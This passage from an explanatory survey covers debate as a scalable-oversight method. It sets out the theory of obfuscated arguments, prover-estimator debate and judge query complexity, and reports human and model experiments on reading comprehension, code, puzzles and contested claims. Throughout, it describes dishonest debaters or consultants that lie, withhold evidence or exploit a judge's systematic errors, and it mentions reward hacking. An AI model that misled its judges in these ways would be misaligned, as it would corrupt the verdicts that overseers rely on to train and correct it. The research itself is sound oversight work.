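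Bob no longer has to guess, because each step must be something a person could judge directly, and the theorem assumes that he can predict what the person would say. He can go through all 100 steps of Alice's argument and name the false one every time. Alice also can't use the trick with RSA-2048, since a person can't directly judge whether a 617-digit number has a factor below X. She might try to break that claim into steps a person could judge by writing out a division for each possible factor, but this would take more than 10³⁰⁰ lines.

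Alice may also supply something that is hard to find but possible to check, such as a plan with a justification for each part. This extends the protocol to the counterparts of NP and MA for problems that involve human judgement, which is about as far as Barnes and Christiano thought debate could go with limited debaters.

The protocol keeps the judge's work small by requiring a lot of work from Alice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model's reasoning may be short even when a version a person could follow would be far too long to write. To defend a program like the translated Bun, Alice would need to explain every part of a million lines of code in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

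### When the steps involve chance

People don't all give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a model reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear flaws, and reviewers may disagree about which studies those are. The protocol treats each such judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. At every step:

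1. Alice states the share of people who would say "yes", such as 75%.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.55 give 0.17.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's share, they record a "yes" and continue as if a person had said it. Here 0.17 is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes".
4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's share. The judge then polls people and rules against Alice if the result differs from her figure by more than a set margin.

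If Bob never objects, the recorded answer to the last step stands. The sum is random if at least one of the numbers is random, so neither debater can choose the outcomes alone.

Small errors in Alice's shares could still add up, so the theorem needs the stability limit K described earlier. The average of many people's answers is stable, but a single changed answer reverses whether an odd number of them said "yes".

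The margin in the poll is 1/(600K). Even at K = 1, the judge has to detect a difference of 0.17 percentage points, which explains the 20 million judgements mentioned earlier. The number of judgements grows with the square of K, reaching 2 billion at K = 10. Any procedure of T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, but the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

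The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and developers can raise this rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified a version of the main theorem with somewhat different constants in Lean, a computer proof checker.

People take part only during training. The debate still runs once the model is in use, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. In the original proposal, the model could answer without debating after training.

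### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid obfuscation without requiring the full argument. They do this by changing who has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
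4. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

If neither debater can find an error, Bob wins. In the original game, Alice would have won.

In the 100-step argument, Bob doesn't know which step is false, so he gives each one a 99% chance of being true. Together, these estimates allow for one false step, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion. To win, she has to find a step where Bob's estimate is wrong. But she doesn't know where the flaw is either, and the steps she picks will be true 99% of the time, as Bob estimated, so she gains nothing on average.

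Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates like these with not much more computation than Alice uses. In the proof, Alice commits to a strategy first, and Bob builds his response by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. Roughly speaking, Bob can use any method Alice has for spotting his mistakes to correct them.

The theorem has two parts. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can beat any dishonest estimator, but only with an argument that splits into solvable subclaims and is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly affect whether the main claim is true. The results focus on questions where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone with access to human judgements could check in a given time.

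In prover-estimator debate, an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one. In the 2023 protocol, by contrast, the guarantee against liars also depended on stability.

Alice may lose with an honest version of the 100-step argument because it is unstable. Every step is true, but a dishonest Bob gives each a 99% chance. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, which is very hard to demonstrate when the judgements are imprecise, yet together the estimates are enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. Suppose instead that the conclusion holds as long as 70 of the 100 steps are true. To cast doubt on it, Bob would have to give many steps a probability far below the real one, and Alice could easily show that one of those estimates was too low.

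For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a reviewer who can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice needs enough tests to make her case convincing even if Bob has doubts about each one. If her code fails in some way that neither of them can identify, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

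An honest prover needs only one stable argument, and training should encourage it to look for one, because it will lose with unstable ones. But some true answers may have no stable argument that a model can find, and the theorem doesn't show how common such answers are. A model trained this way might avoid giving them even when it knows they are right. This could be a serious limitation in bug hunting, where one wrong line can make a whole program unsafe.

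The person still judges only a narrow claim at the end of one path, which is the main advantage over writing out every step. An early version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, and its main theorem contained an error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined as authors.

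### How little the judge has to read

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ignored the debaters' limits and studied only the judge's work. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question or the debate, to be sure of the right verdict, no matter how long the debate is.

The bound of log₂(s) + 3 bits for s logic gates comes from cross-examination. The judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, then one bit for that gate's output and two for its inputs.

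Their main theorem applies this to the judge's own work. In the 2018 game, the judge may have to run a long calculation on the transcript to decide who won. Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. If the question is a million bits long and the judge's calculation has 10¹⁸ gates, the judge reads about 63 bits. For every problem in PSPACE/poly, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This class is PSPACE plus a short hint that may depend on the question's length but not its content.

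The judge can't do much better than this. Each choice of what to read next can depend on the bits read so far, but if the judge reads ℓ bits in total, at most 2^ℓ positions can affect the verdict, so a million-bit question requires at least about 20 bits. No one knows how to prove that ordinary problems need much more. A proof that a problem in NP with n input bits requires the judge to read log₂(n) + 6 bits would also prove that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such lower bound so far is about 5n.

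These results don't help with obfuscated arguments, because they assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. The number of bits read is also a poor measure of human effort. Comparing three bits with the rule for a logic gate takes seconds, while deciding whether a study has a serious flaw could take an afternoon. The theorem shows that the amount of reading need not limit debate, but the debaters' ability and the quality of the judgements still could.

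### Judges who make the same mistake every time

Because the judge reads so little of the argument, the verdict depends heavily on the judge getting that part right. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to 128, and the judge believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. There are 31 primes in the range, but Alice claims 32 and gives true counts for every subrange except those that include 91. Bob plays perfectly and leads the judge to 91, but the judge rules for Alice there. Alice therefore wins every time, although the judge is wrong about only one number in 128.

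A random mistake would do far less damage, because Alice couldn't plan around it and a second verdict would often correct it. She can use a systematic mistake to hide a lie, and training can teach her to find such mistakes by rewarding her whenever she does.

The protocols above don't solve this. Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate define the correct answer by human judgement. If people consistently say that 91 is prime, the theorem's "right answer" is 32. The theorem still holds, but the answer it guarantees contains the judge's error. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions, and their slides list both biased human judgement and obfuscated arguments as problems for future work.

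Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes in a different setting, where a person questions a single model, with no opponent, and accepts a claim after it passes enough checks. The risk of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model says, as long as someone can supply limits on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. More checks make false claims less likely to pass but give true ones more chances to fail. If each of five checks on a true claim goes well 95% of the time, the claim is guaranteed only a 77% chance of acceptance. The problem of the 91 remains, though. A person may be right about 127 numbers in 128, but that average can't serve as a limit if the model can steer the questions towards 91.

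*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They call for urgent work on judge hacking and argue theoretically that diverse juries could reduce it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* also says that in 2025 Irving and the UK AI Security Institute each suggested that debates use several judges.

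Whether a jury helps depends on how many people share the mistake. If 10% of people would get a question wrong and a jury of five random people votes on it, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If 60% would get it wrong, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, so the jury does worse than a single judge. Dishonest debaters would be drawn to questions that most people get wrong, such as those involving popular misconceptions.

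A jury's diversity therefore matters more than its size. A jury with varied training may include enough members who know the answer, while adding people who share the same misconception only makes the wrong verdict more certain. A jury of copies of one model would offer little protection, because a debater that learned to fool one copy would probably fool them all.

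## Debates over a text the judge cannot see

The proofs above do not show how often real judges reach the right answer. Between 2022 and 2024, several experiments measured this by having judges answer questions about short stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge either could not read it or did not have enough time to read it properly.

### Why researchers hid the story

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about long texts. The experiments mostly used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. On the hardest questions, most people choose a wrong answer after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone who reads it without a time limit gets the right one. Of the four options for each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

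*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about people trapped on an alien ship. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who hasn't read it can't know that.

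The researchers imitated a gap in ability between debater and judge by withholding information from the judge, as Irving and colleagues did with the handwritten digit. Fiction suits this purpose because general knowledge is little help in answering questions about a particular story. In 91% of the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer.

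### One and two rounds of argument

The earliest of these experiments restricted judges' access to the text only by limiting their time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers read stories and defended assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to judge each question. All could look through the whole story, while some also got the excerpts and others got both the excerpts and the arguments.

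On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with excerpts. Adding arguments to the excerpts didn't help, and workers who saw both were right 71.7% of the time. About a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading one.

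In the follow-up experiment, Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, chose the best 16 of 32 judges, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges picked the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The differences weren't statistically significant. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without arguments.

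Judges in these experiments could skim the story for five minutes, which gave them a decent alternative to trusting the debaters. This made the experiments a harder test of debate than the later ones. The debates were also so short that a writer who made a false claim in the second round knew nobody could answer it.

### People debating, and GPT-4 debating itself

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge and let debates run until the judge was satisfied. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions, and stated a probability for each answer after every round.

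They compared this with consultancy, in which the consultant had twice the space and a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. People judged every session, including those in which GPT-4 debated or acted as the consultant.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
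| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, the 10-point advantage was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. They ran further checks for this, but it remains a weakness in a comparison of this size.

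GPT-4 showed no such advantage, apparently because it lied badly. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. They could often spot its clumsy lies, but never fully trusted it when it was honest. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. An opponent is most useful when there are convincing lies to expose, and GPT-4 told few. As a debater, it also rarely responded to its opponent's points, and 35% of the material it quoted had already been quoted.

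Accuracy alone hides how confident the judges were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who immediately answered "50%" and stopped would score −1. Judges of human debates did better, averaging −0.89. In the other three conditions, the averages ranged from −1.16 to −1.24, so those judges would have scored better on average by immediately answering "50%". Judges lost points for long sessions and for confident mistakes. For example, giving the right answer a probability of 5% scores −4.3. If developers used these probabilities as training labels, the confident mistakes would do the most harm.

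In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind. The most common problem in consultancy, found in 52% of the mistaken cases, was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Better debaters and more patient judges could reduce the errors in debate, while a more skilful consultant would probably hide evidence better.

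### Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with copies of one model and obtained the gain that GPT-4 had not shown. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo received nearly identical instructions but argued for opposite answers. In each of three rounds, they wrote simultaneously, using up to 150 words each. A consultant had 300 words per round, so that judges read equally long transcripts in both formats.

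For each argument, the model wrote 16 candidates, and a second model that hadn't seen the story chose the most persuasive. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, changes which arguments the judge sees but not the model's weights.

The main human test used 47 questions and 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts across the debate and consultancy formats. A separate set of 24 questions measured how well people guessed without help.

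| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate also beat consultancy when model judges answered a larger set of 400 questions. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, although questions could have steered the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges' confidence helped predict whether their verdicts were right. Discarding debate verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. A developer who doesn't need a label for every question could use this filter to get more accurate labels.

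### What happens when the debaters get more persuasive

Training rewards a debater for persuading the judge, so it matters whether greater persuasiveness helps the truth or the lie. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from four models, using best-of-N sampling and a method in which a critic suggests improvements to an argument. They ran a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

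chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling was rated 141 and GPT-3.5 was rated −60. By the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates if they take turns defending the right answer.

As debaters became more persuasive, they got better at defending both right and wrong answers, but they improved more at defending right ones. When Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, judges were more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

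Developers can compute a win rate from the judge's verdicts alone, so they could select for persuasiveness on questions whose answers nobody knows. But the result comes from choosing among arguments the models already produced, and training could teach the models ways of misleading the judge that do not turn up in 16 attempts.

The models' earlier training with RLHF, which tends to encourage honesty, may also have given the honest debater an advantage. Debaters with the wrong answer often conceded. Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers to make this less common, but they couldn't say whether the result would hold for deceptive models. The competitive debaters in New York had no such reluctance to lie, and their judges still reached 84% accuracy, so honesty training is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

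Human judges were also less accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. Their accuracy was about the same with Claude 2.1 as with GPT-3.5, even though the two models' ratings were far apart. People and models seem to find different things persuasive, so optimising a debater against a model judge may not improve it in the same way for human judges.

### How verified quotations keep the debate honest

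If debaters could say anything about a hidden story, a liar could invent a different one. Michael and colleagues prevented this by highlighting text that came word for word from the story. Khan and colleagues used a program that compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified if it matched. They told judges to trust only verified quotations, though model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

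Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by having GPT-4-Turbo judge three kinds of debate. The judge was least accurate when debaters gave only arguments, more accurate when they gave arguments and quotations, and most accurate when they gave only quotations. In this test, letting the debaters explain their evidence helped the liar more than the honest side. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who responded said they relied mostly on the quotations.

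A verified quotation proves that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. In the alien-ship example, both sides quoted the ship saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. No quotation can show that the story has no bounty hunters. The honest side can only point out that its opponent hasn't quoted a line mentioning them. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to point out such gaps, but 26% of the debates that were judged wrongly still had a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

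Other subjects would need other kinds of evidence. In the Bun case, a debater could show the reviewer the library's documentation or run the code. Something a model had absorbed from thousands of training examples would be harder to verify, since there might be no single passage to quote.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

Access to the hidden story gives the debaters more information than the judge, but it doesn't make them better at reasoning. In the alien-ship case, the judge could follow every step of the argument and lacked only the text. A judge facing a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics might not know whether it was right even with every line available.

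Several results suggest that much of the gain came from finding evidence. Quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments, and in 2022 excerpts helped the workers but arguments didn't. Model judges were also most accurate after only one or two rounds. In a one-round debate, both sides write at the same time, so the judge benefits from seeing evidence for both answers but not from rebuttals.

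In the New York experiment, judges did worse with human consultants than with debaters, even though consultants quoted more text per round and revealed 5.8% of the story compared with 3.5%. More evidence is therefore not the whole explanation for debate's advantage. Judges lacked the passage that a dishonest consultant had reason to leave out and an opponent would have had reason to quote. Debate seems to have worked here as a search for evidence by two parties with opposite interests, which is useful but narrower than settling a difficult chain of reasoning.

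Stronger model judges also gained more from debate, and GPT-3.5 became less accurate as a judge when debates ran beyond two rounds. A judge that really is weak might therefore gain less than these figures suggest. When Khan and colleagues hid no information, debate generally didn't help.

The stories may also have been too easy to reveal the problem of obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues didn't find such arguments to be a significant problem. They tried to avoid questions that a single quotation could easily settle, but a few short passages were usually enough to decide a debate, which leaves a dishonest debater little room to build an argument with many steps.

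### A consultant who has to lie half the time

The comparison with consultancy may have made debate look better than it should. In both experiments, the consultant defended a randomly assigned answer, so half the consultants had to argue for something false. Roger (2024) objected in *Open consultancy* that this is a weak baseline and that researchers should let the consultant choose which answer to defend.

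In the New York results, judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. If consultants had chosen the right answer nine times out of ten, judges would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than in the debates. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted whatever the consultant said.

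In Roger's proposal, developers train the consultant to choose the side it can defend most convincingly, then take its choice as the answer. Suppose the judge is so easily distracted that the truth wins only 55% of debates, and the consultant can't predict when this will happen. The consultant then earns the highest average reward by always defending the truth, so its choice is always right. Roger estimated a 70% chance that a consultant trained this way would beat debate on QuALITY.

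One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied that the 50% rule was meant to make the comparison fair. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% by deferring to it, so the experiment would show little about whether supervision helped. The researcher added that debaters trained to win could also choose their answers, and would learn the same thing as the consultant. Roger accepted this and agreed that a forced consultant is useful for testing whether a debate protocol works. But he still thought that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted model should compare debate with the strongest alternative.

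Another commenter questioned whether the truth is more convincing than a lie when nobody argues against the lie. A judge might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational and, on another day, a proof that it is irrational, and would notice the conflict only by comparing the two. If the lie is more convincing, a consultant who can choose a side will argue for the lie every time, whereas one assigned a side at random will argue for the truth half the time.

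Roger attributed most of consultancy's poor performance to noise in the judge's verdicts. If so, a majority vote over repeated verdicts should improve it. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, voting removed about 19% of the errors in debate but made consultancy slightly worse, which suggests that a dishonest consultant misled this judge consistently. Combining the verdicts of several people improved consultancy, but debate still did better.

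Later designs let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, or showed the judge a separate consultancy for each side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on the same stories and found that the paired consultancies came close to matching debate.

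## Debates in which the judge sees everything

Debaters in the hidden-story experiments could help the judge just by quoting the right passage. A reviewer of the Bun translation, by contrast, can read all the code and still can't tell whether it works. Later experiments came closer to this situation by showing the judge the same question and material as the debaters. The debaters could then help only through what they already knew or how well they reasoned.

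### Nine tasks and four judges

Google DeepMind ran the first broad test of this kind. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) turned nine existing question sets into choices between the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, using 128 questions from each set. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no hidden material and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. The last set included images, which the judge could also see.

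Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, and four models of different strengths judged the debates. None of these models had any training in debate, which Kenton's 2026 study added. In the comparison condition, a single consultant argued for the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. But a developer also needs to know whether debate beats having the judge answer the question alone, which takes much less work. On the five text-only sets where nothing was hidden from the judge, whether debate did better depended on the judge.

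| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and so was already as capable as the debaters. Debate helped the two judges of intermediate strength a little or not at all. On the image questions, the difference between debate and answering alone wasn't significant either. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma, but all the judges did best when they could read the article.

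Cutting the debate from three rounds to one didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy. Picking the most persuasive of four candidate arguments seemed to make a debater more likely to win, but it didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate, because picking the best of several arguments is a simple way to approximate training a debater to win. Stronger debaters made verdicts slightly more accurate, mostly when the article was hidden from the judge, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found with the stories.

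The judges may be part of the problem, because developers train models heavily on answering questions and probably much less on weighing two opposing arguments. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict didn't help and sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges that reason for themselves pay less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. They suggest training models specifically to judge debates.

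### What a consultant would learn

Roger had objected that a consultant who must lie half the time is a weak baseline. To see what happens when the model picks a side, Kenton and colleagues reanalyzed their data, keeping only the consultancies in which the consultant had argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. They filtered the debates the same way, based on one of the two debaters.

Judges believed these consultants about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Judges in the debates did slightly worse than judges hearing consultants when the model had chosen the right answer, and much better when it had chosen the wrong one. When judges could see everything, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same in both formats.

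Even so, the two sets of labels wouldn't be equally useful for training. A judge who always believes the consultant rewards the model's existing mistakes along with its correct answers. In a debate, more of the judge's errors are rejections of the model's correct answers, and fewer of the model's mistakes are rewarded.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for this reason. A judge who simply trusted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, would have been over 90% accurate on a sample of school mathematics problems. They propose measuring how much more the model earns by telling the truth:

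score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

The probability the judge gives to the model's answer is p(true) when the model argues for the truth and p(false) when it argues for a falsehood. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, their natural logarithms differ by about 0.29, and training a model on this judge's verdicts favors honesty. For a judge who fully trusts the model, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

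The experiment used 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a calculator for some of the debaters. Debate produced the largest score difference. Consultancy did worse than leaving the judge alone, and worse than showing it one unopposed argument that it couldn't question. Conversation seems to have given the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. The demonstration was small and used a single judge model, so the result may reflect GPT-4o mini more than consultancy. But the measure answers part of Roger's objection, since it doesn't depend on how often today's models happen to pick the truth.

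### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, describes an experiment that removed forced lying from both debate and consultancy. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem and defends it. In debate, but not in consultancy, a critic then decides whether it agrees and explains why. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The proposer and critic can both win, so the debate is closer to a code review than to the zero-sum game of 2018.

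The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
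|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points, not significant |

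The gains are in macro-F1, a measure that doesn't reward a judge for approving everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves them all is 70% accurate but useless for catching errors. The F1 score measures how well a judge identifies one kind of solution:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

This judge has 70 hits and 30 false alarms for correct solutions, which gives an F1 score of 0.82. It has no hits for incorrect solutions, which gives an F1 score of 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, or 0.41. A judge who caught 20 of the 30 incorrect solutions and wrongly rejected 7 correct ones would have an accuracy of 83% and a macro-F1 of 0.79.

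Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, because it tended to reject correct solutions when it saw no arguments, and its most common change with debate was to accept more of them. Reward hacking succeeds when judges approve wrong solutions, so a method that mainly reduces this error is well suited to producing training labels.

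The researchers looked for what separated the pairings that benefited from those that didn't. Every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the models for which debate failed, so this didn't explain the difference. Two other things did:

- **The critic had to be the better classifier.** Where debate helped, the critic's verdicts on solutions were more accurate than those of the judge working from the solution alone. In the other two pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good.
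- **The judge had to check what the critic said.** The researchers reviewed transcripts to see whether judges worked through the problem themselves. Among verdicts that turned out to be right, gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. The judges that benefited from debate did so in at least 91% of debates.

Weak judges seem to have summarised the critic's claims without checking them. A Bun reviewer would do the same if they repeated in their verdict a claim that the library closes the pipe late, without opening the library's documentation.

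Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge who copied the critic's verdict would have scored about the same, and the only evidence that judges did more than copy comes from the transcript reviews. Copying would be fine with an honest critic, but the judge's checking would be the only protection against one that had learned to mislead, and this experiment didn't include such a critic.

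Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On code, adding a second independent consultant didn't match the effect of adding a critic, so debate's advantage there didn't come only from using more computation. The version that worked with the least computation was to write an answer, get one critique and ask the judge, which is almost the procedure that Saunders and colleagues tested with human labellers in 2022. Rebuttals might matter more when debaters train against each other, or when a critic has a reason to lie.

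The researchers call their rule a hypothesis, and five pairings are too few to establish it. In every pairing, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. Both puzzle pairings benefited from debate, but only one of the three coding pairings did. The puzzle pairings also used the most capable models, so the result could partly reflect something about puzzles, or about capable judges in general.

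The researchers recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic, before using debate to label answers. This seems sensible, but for a new research plan or a million-line program, a developer would have to run these tests on easier problems and assume the results carried over.

### People with opinions about the question

A program can check code, but some questions need human judgement, and people already have opinions on many of them. Researchers have worried since 2018 that judges will accept whichever argument matches their existing view.

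Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. They asked 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side.

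| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among people with mainstream views, at 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics. (The text calls the sceptics' figure non-significant, with p = 0.2, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.) Both groups improved by about 7 points after a debate, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate.

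When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, 75% of the judges who had been wrong changed their minds, but so did 51% of those who had been right. Being too easily persuaded by a lone advocate was at least as big a problem as stubbornness. Adding an opponent made judges less likely to be talked out of a correct answer. Mainstream judges abandoned one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

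Judges' stated confidence also matched outcomes better after debates than after consultancies, though only slightly better than if they had always said "50%". Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower scores are better, and always saying "50%" scores 0.25.

The experiment has a weakness as a test of the 2018 worry, because sceptics and mainstream judges were almost equally accurate before the debates, at 62% and 64%. A person's general view of the pandemic therefore did little to predict whether they would get a particular claim right. The debaters also brought in outside evidence, which may account for some of the gain, as it did in the story experiments.

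### Starting from a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, released in October 2026, reports an experiment designed so that beliefs would matter more. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects and asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They aimed for about half the participants in each condition to hold a false belief about the general question. Participants then considered a narrower question on the same subject, for which the false belief suggested the wrong answer. One such question was whether the United States restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or merely funded some research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

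Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued the two sides in three rounds of up to 100 words each. In the supersonic debate, one pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Nothing was hidden from participants, but they had agreed not to look anything up and had no verified quotations. A participant who had never heard of Concorde therefore had to decide which debater sounded more believable.

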